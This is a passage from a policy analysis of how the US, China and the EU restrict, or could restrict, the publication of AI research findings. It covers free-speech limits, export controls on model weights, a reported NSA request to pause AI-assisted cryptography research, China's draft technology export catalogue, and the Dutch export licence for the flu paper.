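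Mark and Scher apply the test to a scheme for classifying AI research and conclude that it would be a "classic prior restraint" and so presumptively unconstitutional. To enforce a secrecy label against a publisher, the government would have to go to court, as it did over the Pentagon Papers, and present hard evidence of harm. Judges in the 1979 hydrogen bomb case knew what the weapon could do, but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, could point to no comparable demonstration for AI. Their doubts about this scheme are more persuasive because their paper is sympathetic to restrictions and one of them works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

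The damage from most AI papers would also not be "immediate". A paper on a cheaper training method causes damage only if someone reads it, builds a model, and uses the model to do harm. A paper that describes a working attack on a widely used computer system could cause damage in fewer steps. University research probably has the best protection, since courts have a long record of defending academic freedom. Mark and Scher expect some protection for company research too, but acknowledge that judges may treat it as commercial speech, which gets less.

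Mark and Scher compare AI software to the plans of a skyscraper, which have both an expressive and a structural part. Engineers write training algorithms in readable text, and discuss and improve them, so these are probably speech. People don't use model weights to communicate with each other. Weights instruct a machine, which makes them more like object code, the compiled form of a program, which the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling on source code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reaches the same view. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, adds that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would target what they do, and that courts have upheld laws of this kind even for source code.

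Courts can treat code as speech and still bar people from posting it. The best example is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios won an order under copyright law to take it down. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order, because Congress had targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Judges apply a milder test to such "content-neutral" rules, asking whether they serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

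A developer could still argue that weights differ from a DVD program because the machine they run produces language. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes not waiting for the answer: any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections from the start, whether or not the Constitution turns out to require them. The protections that courts have demanded of licensing schemes for films, parades and adult bookshops give an idea of what this would involve. Mark and Scher list four of them:

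- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- prompt decisions;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The present export system would fall well short of this list. The 2018 Act excludes BIS's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A licensing law for weights that included all four protections might survive a court challenge. The same protections would help a law on papers less, because a court would probably treat a rule that singles out certain findings as a restriction on content and demand a much stronger justification.

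Informal pressure avoids most of these limits. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private parties to suppress speech but may not coerce them. The distinction matters only if someone sues, and an AI company that depends on federal goodwill for contracts and licences has strong reasons not to.

### From satellite imagery to Claude Fable 5

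The federal government first wrote an export control for a specific kind of AI software in January 2020. BIS required a licence to send certain programs for training neural networks on satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. The control covered only programs that let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in the images and then train a network to find more of them. BIS introduced it as a temporary measure. The public-domain exemption applied, so a researcher could avoid the licence by putting the program online.

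In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being, because the evidence of added risk was too thin. Six months later, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS introduced a control on weights as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mainly concerned exports of AI chips, but it also added controls on "certain closed artificial intelligence (AI) model weights", as BIS described them in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about the scale of the largest systems at the time.

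Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule's new control on weights applied only to models whose developers kept the weights private. A company that would have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre abroad could have published them online without one. This follows from the structure of the EAR, though it seems perverse if the aim is to keep the weights from rivals. The officials who wrote the rule chose not to make an exception for weights like the one for gun files.

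The Commerce Department never enforced its control on model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. On 13 May the Trump administration announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The law firm Pillsbury recounts that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO that November whether the press release was a rule, which the department would have had to submit to Congress. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it in mid-March. By then the government had abandoned the control on weights in practice but had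 not formally repealed it, which left companies to judge their own risk.

The Trump administration then used export controls more aggressively than its predecessor. On 12 June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Americans lost access as well. The administration lifted the order on 30 June. At the end of the month *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a post on the blog thezvi, reported that "more than 100 American institutions" had Mythos back but that the public was still without Fable, and called the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a "creative use of export controls".

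It is fair to call the June order "creative". A customer who sends questions to a hosted model receives answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS had generally treated running software for customers in this way as a service, not an export of the software. The order showed that the government was willing to act against a named product within days, and that Anthropic would comply before any court considered the matter. It did not stop the company from publishing a paper about either model.

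Officials then turned to open models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) describes discussions in Washington that July about banning the use of Chinese AI models in the US. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work for a model anyone can already download only if they target the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, threatened to use export controls. He could not have imposed them himself, because the Commerce Department issues the licences, but after June a company had reason to take such a threat seriously.

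Congress has been slower than the executive. One bill, known as GAAIA, would require developers of large frontier models to write plans for managing risk, under a testing system that the Cato Institute calls "pseudo-independent". It would also require them to disclose more, which doesn't count as a publication restriction. If Congress wanted to control the publication of findings, the annual defence bill would be a likely place to do it, because it passes nearly every December and members attach unrelated technology measures to it.

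### The cryptography pause

The clearest federal attempt to control findings made with AI began in private in the summer of 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies reported this to the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause.

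The fullest account of what followed is a Reuters report of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been "in a holding pattern" since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

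*NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) sets out how the story emerged. The Information, a technology news site, first reported OpenAI's pause. On 2 December the NSA publicly warned that important encryption was weaker than people had believed. The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 December the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said they were limiting customers' ability to look for such weaknesses.

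The NSA has more lasting measures in mind, according to the Reuters report in Geo News, and has sent the companies a draft. The proposals would:

- require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography;
- limit how far commercial users of AI can search cryptographic algorithms for weaknesses;
- give the NSA a first look at any significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking.

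The last of these is prepublication review. In 1981 the NSA could get only a voluntary version. It is now dealing with a few companies instead of a profession, and the companies are more willing to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "who sees what when" was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make".

A clearance requirement could restrict publication even more than the first look. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign agreements, often lifelong, to submit their writing for official review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer whose book contained no classified information. A mathematician who took a clearance to keep working on code-breaking might therefore give up the right to publish freely on the subject, and the government could cite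 the signed agreement in response to a First Amendment challenge. Foreign staff would be worse off. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed claims that it had asked companies to pause the research. Three news organisations had by then independently reported the request, and Altman's remarks make little sense unless the government had claimed a say over the work. Officials probably asked for something, but they may not have considered it a request to "pause", and the agency could believe it isn't slowing AI in general while it holds up one line of mathematics.

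Reuters could not determine whether the NSA means its proposals to be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. Their scope matters most for publication, because a rule for three companies would leave university cryptographers free to publish what they find with the same models, unless the limits on commercial users stopped them from finding it. No one has reported what the NSA said would happen to a company that refused.

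Existing law would let the government restrict some sharing of code-breaking research, but would give it less power over publication. The EAR's encryption controls already cover technology for developing code-breaking tools, which by default needs a licence for every destination except Canada. So a company could need permission to share an unpublished method with a foreign employee. But the same company could post the method as a paper and be outside the EAR, because the rule that keeps published encryption under the EAR applies to software, not to written technology. The ownership requirement would be an obstacle to classifying the method unless the company worked under a government contract. To stop an author determined to publish, the NSA would need a new rule, a signed agreement or an injunction.

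The government would find it easier to get an injunction here than for most AI research, because a working attack on a common algorithm is a concrete danger of the kind that Mark and Scher found missing in 2025. But the companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat, and a publisher's lawyers would quote that statement to argue that the danger is not "immediate", as the test requires. The government would also face the problem that ended the *Progressive* case. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies could do the same research and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts were already arguing that controls would harm national security.

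VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". These reviews concern products rather than research findings, but they suggest that the public record understates how much the government intervenes.

### The US answer in 2025 and now

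The table applies the broad and strict readings to each measure. A rule on weights or access alone counts on neither.

| Measure | What it controls | Broad reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval clause in defence contracts | Release of unclassified results from contract work | Yes | No, because the contractor agrees to it |
| Imagery software control, 2020 | Sending unpublished software abroad | Yes | No, because publishing needs no licence |
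| Model weights rule, January 2025 | Exports of closed weights | No | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order, June 2026 | Access to two models | No | No |
| NSA request to pause, 2026 | Carrying out cryptography research with AI | Doubtful | No |
| NSA draft rules, December 2026 | Findings, researchers and users | Yes | Not unless they become binding |

By the end of 2025, the US narrowly met the broad reading of the question, through contract terms and licence rules that affected few researchers and that most forecasters probably didn't have in mind. The answer was no if we count only new measures aimed at AI findings since the question appeared in December 2023, because the one prominent candidate, the weights rule, exempted whatever developers published.

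On the strict reading, a resolver working from public evidence would have to answer no for 2025. The true answer could still be yes, because a single secrecy order on a private inventor's AI patent application would count, and some of the inventions under these orders may well involve AI. The government releases totals for the orders without describing the inventions.

In December 2026 the broad answer is a much firmer yes. The pause alone is a doubtful case, since it stops people from doing research and only incidentally from publishing it. The draft rules are a better case because, if the Reuters report is right, a federal agency has drafted a proposal to see private findings before anyone else does and has sent it to the companies concerned. The proposals apply to code-breaking because AI companies do it with AI, which is a reply to the objection that code-breaking is mathematics and not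 AI research.

The strict answer is still no. It would stay no if the NSA had to be shown findings first but could only comment on them. It would become yes if the agency could also hold a paper back, or if the government required researchers to hold clearances that obliged them to submit papers for approval. BIS could also change the answer to yes by requiring a licence to post a description of an attack, as it already does for gun files.

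## China: the technology export catalogue, secrecy review and open-source release

China's export rules, like those of the US, exempt technology that is already public, but an October 2026 draft treats open-source release as a kind of export. The Chinese government can also block a paper's publication through secrecy law. Universities and companies apply much of that law internally, where outsiders can't observe it.

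### How the export catalogue works

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology keep a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. According to *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, no one may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires MOFCOM's approval. Any other technology may be exported freely, though the exporter must register the contract with MOFCOM after signing it. "Export" includes selling or licensing a patent, handing over a technical secret and providing a technical service, whether through trade, investment or technical cooperation.

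A company that wants to export restricted technology first applies for a letter of intent, which the two ministries have 30 working days to grant or refuse. It may negotiate the substance of a deal only once it has the letter. It then submits the signed contract, and MOFCOM has another 15 working days to decide on the licence. This procedure depends on there being a foreign buyer and a contract. A researcher who posts a paper online has neither, which is one reason it is hard to say how the catalogue applies to publication.

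Officials have wide discretion over technology exports. MOFCOM's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023), an earlier edition of the catalogue, allows export bans on grounds including national security, the public interest and public morals. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition, notes that the catalogue doesn't explain how officials review applications. Technology with both civilian and military uses falls under a separate export control law. *AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two systems as parallel but only partly overlapping.

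AI became prominent in the catalogue in August 2020, when the ministries added voice-controlled interfaces, automated exam marking and personalised recommendations based on data analysis to the restricted list. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's US business. The revision meant ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to include its recommendation algorithm in the sale.

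China's 2020 export controls didn't stop ByteDance from publishing research on recommendation systems. In 2022 its engineers released a paper on Monolith, the company's real-time recommendation system, and there is no known case of officials punishing anyone for it. The controls therefore seem to have restricted commercial deals but not papers.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. According to the announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI items cover large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. A ministry spokesperson says 14 of the 40 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). These totals cover all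 three fields, so they don't show how many AI technologies would be prohibited and how many restricted.

The main AI items appear in that interview, in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

| Area | Would be prohibited | Would be restricted |
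|---|---|---|
| Large models | Core technology of models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size, and models above the technical thresholds |
| Agents | Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above a set level of performance |
| Cybersecurity | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
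| Chips and information processing | | Design of some advanced AI chips; voiceprint recognition |

"Core data" and "important data" are legal terms for information that bears on national security, with "core" the more sensitive of the two.

Yuyuan Tantian gives three thresholds for large models: training that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), or capability among the world's top ten. The US used the same computing threshold for its abandoned control on closed weights. At least two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The top-ten test is harder to apply, because a model can drop out of the ranking when a rival releases a better one. The ministry leaves exporters to judge whether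 the rules cover their technology.

These thresholds apply to models rather than research findings. A paper about a cheaper training method has no parameter count, and it is unclear whether the method becomes restricted once a company uses it to train a model above the threshold. The cybersecurity items are more likely to affect research directly, because they cover techniques that an academic might well write up.

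The draft doesn't cover access to a restricted model through an app, a website or an API. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, cut off foreign users of two hosted models. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company could get an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud.

The catalogue changes were open for public comment until 15 November, but one part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on a ministry website. MOFCOM requires registration when:

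- an owner transfers the technology to someone abroad;
- an owner in China licenses it for use abroad;
- the owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity;
- the ministry specifically demands it.

The exporter must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal. The duty also covers exports begun but not completed by 16 October. The announcement doesn't mention approval or refusal, so for now the exporter has to inform the ministry but apparently doesn't need its permission.

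### Whether a first release needs a licence

The ministry's spokesperson said that several kinds of AI export, including open-sourcing, would qualify for "automatic licences and other facilitation measures". The ministry calls this 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". The draft also exempts technology that has *already* entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or other means.

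The exemption would cover technology that is "already" public, such as a model that has been online for a year. A restricted model that hasn't been released isn't yet public, so the more natural reading is that its first open-source release is an export and needs a licence, which the ministry would grant automatically. After that, anyone could share the technology freely. If release itself were enough to make a model exempt, no open-source release would need a licence, and there would be no reason to offer automatic ones.

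Companies' behaviour since October supports this reading. On 22 October a post by Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The temporary rules appear to cover open-sourcing, presumably because an open-source licence authorises people abroad to use the technology. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, notes that her publication had not verified the post and that neither company had immediately responded to Reuters. Her article translates the post as saying that the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests that officials gave permission. The Chinese original says only that they completed the formalities and then the releases.

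The position of academic papers is less clear. The ministry mentions them only in the exemption for technology that is already public, not in its list of exports that get automatic licences. There are at least three ways to interpret this:

- Publishing a paper isn't an export, because the author neither transfers ownership nor licenses anything. This fits the registration rules and the ministry's apparent tolerance of papers since 2020.
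- Publishing a paper is an export and gets an automatic licence, like open-sourcing. The ministry's list of examples ends with a word meaning "and so on", so it may not be complete.
- Publishing a paper is an export and needs an ordinary licence. The general rules count handing over a technical secret as an export, and a paper can hand a secret to everyone at once.

The first is the most plausible. The last would require thousands of authors to use a procedure designed for commercial contracts, and MOFCOM would probably have announced it if it wanted this. But the ministry has shown it can write such a rule. In its October 2025 notice on rare-earth technology, it exempted whatever was already public but threatened penalties for anyone who disclosed controlled technology to the public without permission. It suspended the notice the following month. The published explanations of the AI draft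 contain no similar threat.

Licences, even automatic ones, are only for restricted technology. The law doesn't allow anyone to export prohibited technology. If open-sourcing is an export, a Chinese security researcher could not lawfully release new code that uses AI to generate malicious software. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-sourcing "AI technologies" in general, so officials could claim that the promise covers this code too, but that would defeat the purpose of the ban. It is unclear whether the researcher could get round the ban by publishing the method in a Chinese journal first, since the ministry's test is whether technology moves from inside China to outside.

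People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) explains that "open-sourcing" an AI model mostly means releasing its weights. This matters for the forecast because a licence rule for weights alone would not restrict research findings. But the catalogue covers technologies, not just finished models, and the code for an AI system that finds software vulnerabilities could well be the main product of a research project.

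China's leaders have reasons to keep releases easy. People's Daily puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that support for open weights helps offset China's shortage of computing power. They expect the government to allow free release of basic models, review the security of frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. The October draft only partly matches this forecast, because an automatic licence for open-sourcing would leave little room for a security review.

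Moonshot tested the registration duty in November, when it released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily praised the release and called the model the largest open-source model in the world, but didn't mention registration. The model would almost certainly exceed the size threshold, since its predecessor did. If Moonshot did register, the duty was light enough not to prevent the release.

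The ministries are not known to have issued a final catalogue since the comment period ended. The previous full revision took about a year, from a draft in December 2022 to a final text on 21 December 2023, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). That text took effect immediately and cut the list from 164 items to 134. The next revision took about six and a half months, from January to July 2025. At the pace of these two revisions, the AI items would become binding between spring and autumn 2027.

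### Secrecy law and unofficial guidance

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, applies to research whether or not it leaves the country. Officials can classify scientific and technological information that affects national security or interests, and anyone who discloses it can go to prison. Under rules from 2015, however, officials may not classify a technology that is already public in China or abroad, or one whose spread they can't effectively control. These limits would make many AI methods hard to classify, because several laboratories often find the same thing within months.

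The 2024 revision also requires state bodies and institutions to protect "work secrets", information that could do some harm if disclosed but is not a state secret. This gives a cautious official a reason to hold back unclassified work.

Most researchers encounter secrecy law through prepublication review. Institutions must check material for secrets before they release it, and many universities check individual papers. Typically, the author declares that a manuscript contains no secrets, a supervisor or department confirms this, and the university issues a certificate. Many Chinese journals ask for this certificate at submission. The review is probably a formality for most AI papers, given how many Chinese authors publish at international conferences. But a university can refuse to issue the certificate, and there is no public record of how often this happens.

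Two other written rules control findings more directly. Since 2018, authors whose work used government money have had to give the underlying data to their institution before publishing in a foreign journal that requires the data. Since 2021, anyone who finds a security flaw in a network product has generally had to wait for the maker to fix it before publishing the details, and may not send unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker. In December 2021, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division after one of the division's engineers reported a serious flaw in Log4j to the software's American maintainers before telling the ministry.

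The 2021 rule restricts publication itself. It applies equally to flaws that AI systems discover, though it isn't a rule about AI. As more researchers use AI to find flaws, the rule will cover more findings made with AI, without any change to its text.

Press reports suggest that Chinese authorities issue unwritten guidance. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the US, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. If the report is accurate, officials were trying to limit what researchers disclosed in conversation, but not what they published.

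RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing Reuters, describes discussions in July 2026 about a more severe measure, which would make stealing or leaking a Chinese company's model technology an offence under the National Security Law. Depending on how officials defined a leak, this could deter employees from publishing or even discussing their work. Announcement No. 48, which the ministries issued under trade law, does not include such an offence.

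### How companies influence the rules

The ministry's spokesperson said officials had organised assessments by research institutes and industry bodies before publishing the October draft, and had "fully listened" to major companies. Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the draft reflected many of the companies' concerns and suggestions. They had seen a version from several months earlier, and said officials had kept adjusting the AI items to match developments in the industry.

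Press reports from the summer name some of the participants. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies in closed-door talks that MOFCOM led. The options discussed ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. The ministry also consulted major semiconductor companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

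The October draft is much closer to the lenient end of that range, at least for open-source releases. Company pressure may explain this, but the government's own interest in spreading Chinese models would also have favored leniency. The lawyers' account is also weak evidence, because it reached the public through a state-affiliated outlet that was trying to reassure businesses. Comparing the early version with the published one would be a better test, but the early version isn't public.

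An earlier case is more independent evidence that companies can change a rule. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, says in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. In 2023 officials drafted a rule that would have required all sources of training data to comply with the government's information controls. The final rule was looser and exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. That exemption protects much of the research that a publication restriction would affect.

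No one can calculate how much $15 million of lobbying would change the chance of a Chinese restriction. China has no public register of what companies spend on lobbying. Companies gain influence through official consultations, personal contacts and the technical knowledge that ministries need, none of which has a visible price. Most proposals and objections also stay private, so researchers can't count the failed attempts.

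A foreign donor would also face a legal obstacle. Since 2017, Chinese law has barred overseas non-governmental organisations from conducting or funding political activities in mainland China. A foundation that paid for a lobbying campaign there could do more harm than good, because it could endanger its Chinese partners and might make officials more suspicious of the policy itself.

### China's status in 2025 and now

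On the broad reading, China was regulating the publication of AI research by the end of 2025, because secrecy review applied to AI papers from many universities and limited what they could release. Someone who counts only measures aimed at AI since December 2023 would have to rely on the reported travel guidance, which is much weaker evidence.

Whether China regulated the publication of AI research in 2025, on a strict reading, depends on how a resolver interprets secrecy review. The review counts if a researcher at a state university needs permission to publish an unclassified paper, but not if the government owns state universities' research or if reviewers only look for information that is already classified. On the public evidence, no is the better answer, because there is no documented case of officials blocking an unclassified AI paper that the state didn't own. Someone who could see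 universities' refusals might conclude otherwise.

As of December 2026, the broad answer is a firmer yes, because China legally requires registration for listed AI technologies and has published a plan to require licences for them. Even if the open-sourcing clause covered only weights, the items on malicious code and software vulnerabilities would still cover research methods.

The strict answer is still no, because registration gives the ministry information but no stated power to refuse. The final catalogue could change this as soon as it takes effect if it treats the first release of code or a paper as an export and either prohibits the technology or lets officials refuse a licence. If it confirms that papers are outside the rules and that officials must grant every open-source licence, the answer will stay no unless another law changes it.

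## The European Union: dual-use export rules, research freedom and divided powers

The EU can act only where its 27 member states have given it power by treaty. That power covers trade policy and most rules for products sold across borders, but national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". An EU restriction on AI papers would therefore probably be a trade rule, a product rule or a condition on EU research funding. If France declared a laboratory's findings secret, it would do so under French law, so the forecasting question about the EU would still resolve as no.

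If the EU regulates the publication of AI research, it will most likely do so through trade law. The EU already licenses exports of technical knowledge, and one member state has used EU export law to license a scientific paper.

### How the Dual-Use Regulation treats knowledge

The main law is the Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. It requires a licence to export any item listed in its Annex I from the EU. The list covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporting includes emailing technology to people outside the EU or making it available to them online. National authorities issue the licences, so a researcher in Rotterdam applies to the Dutch government.

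Annex I mostly controls knowledge through goods. Technology needs a licence if it is "required" to develop, produce or use something on the list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the whole list, keeps three exemptions:

- information in the public domain, meaning that it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination";
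- basic scientific research, meaning work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective";
- the minimum information necessary for a patent application.

The first two exemptions are narrower than their American counterparts. US rules expressly let an author send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign editor, while the EU definition covers only what "has been made available". The US exemption for fundamental research depends largely on whether the researchers intend to publish, while the EU exemption depends largely on why they did the work. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that the meaning of "basic scientific research" is still unclear and that the term is applied inconsistently. Official guidance suggests using a nine-level scale of technological maturity, on which work at levels 1 and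 2 is usually exempt. Level 3 is an experimental proof of concept, so an AI paper with a working program and test results could easily be too mature for the exemption.

Annex I does not name AI models, weights or training methods. It has long included chips and computers designed to work like neural networks, along with the knowledge needed to develop them. The September 2026 update took effect on 20 November. It added more advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by an export-software company, lists no AI models among the additions.

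Two older parts of the list could still cover research done with AI. One controls technology for developing "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run. This control exempts people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The other part controls technology for developing code-breaking equipment. A European mathematician who uses an AI model to find a practical attack on a common encryption standard may therefore already hold controlled technology.

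Under the European Union's regulation (2021), the Commission can change Annex I only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international export-control groups or treaties. The most important group for computing, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, and Russia has blocked updates since 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, which let the Commission add the blocked items, such as quantum computers, in a new "500 series". The new list took effect on 15 November, after the European Parliament and the member governments had two months to object. On that precedent, the EU could list an AI technology within about six months of an agreement among all 27 governments.

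A single member state can also act first by controlling unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and other members can then require licences for the same items. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the latest collection of these national lists, from July. A Dutch or Spanish entry for AI would begin as a national measure but would look more like an EU one each time another country applied it through the regulation.

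American pressure might also lead to a national entry. The Netherlands stopped exports of ASML's advanced chipmaking machines to China under such pressure. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry organisation, reports that the Commission wants more central control partly so that single countries don't face such pressure alone.

### The Dutch licence for a flu paper

In late 2011, while American advisers were considering Ron Fouchier's paper on bird flu, many Dutch officials wanted to block it outright. They had no law for that purpose, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), but they did have the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation. That regulation, since replaced, listed highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and related technical data.

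The American request to cut the paper may have strengthened their position. According to an NPR report cited in CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, Fouchier lost the basic-research exemption when he agreed to remove details, because he was no longer sharing the work in full. If that account is right, agreeing to a voluntary request helped make the export rules apply to his paper.

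Dutch officials also concluded that the work wasn't basic research. Fouchier didn't want to set a precedent and replied that his team would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", as quoted in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government described it as a licence to send the manuscript to the US for publication in *Science*.

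His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the study was basic research and that the methods were already public. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the judges held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", that they should read exceptions strictly, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. Fouchier had helped the government's case by also promoting the study as useful for surveillance and vaccines.

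In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Erasmus had asked for a licence and got one, so there had been no case for the lower court to hear. The appeal judges didn't decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government had the right to require a licence.

The Dutch government believed the process had proved it right. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on a biosecurity code for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law that most people thought scientists still had to apply for a licence. Anyone who wanted to contest that requirement would have to go to court before applying. A researcher who did so would have to hold back the paper during years of litigation or publish it and risk prosecution.

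The case also raised practical questions. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although it could spread around the world within minutes. Fouchier had announced his first results at a conference in Malta before anyone asked for a permit. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, concludes that licensing publication raises legal and practical problems and that the basic-research exemption is contentious in both Europe and the US.

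The licence delayed the paper by only about a month after Washington changed its mind. The case would still count under the strict reading if the paper had been about AI, because the author needed permission to publish.

### Which steps would repeat for an AI paper

| Step | Flu paper, 2012 | New method for training AI | Attack on encryption found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the knowledge on the EU list? | Yes | No | Possibly, as code-breaking technology |
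| Does publishing involve an export? | Yes, sending it to a US journal | Usually, through a foreign journal, conference or server | Usually |
| Is it basic research? | No, according to the annulled ruling | Often doubtful, because the aim is a better model | Doubtful if the attack is practical |
| Do officials know in time? | Yes, by months | Rarely | Perhaps, if the finder warns the government |

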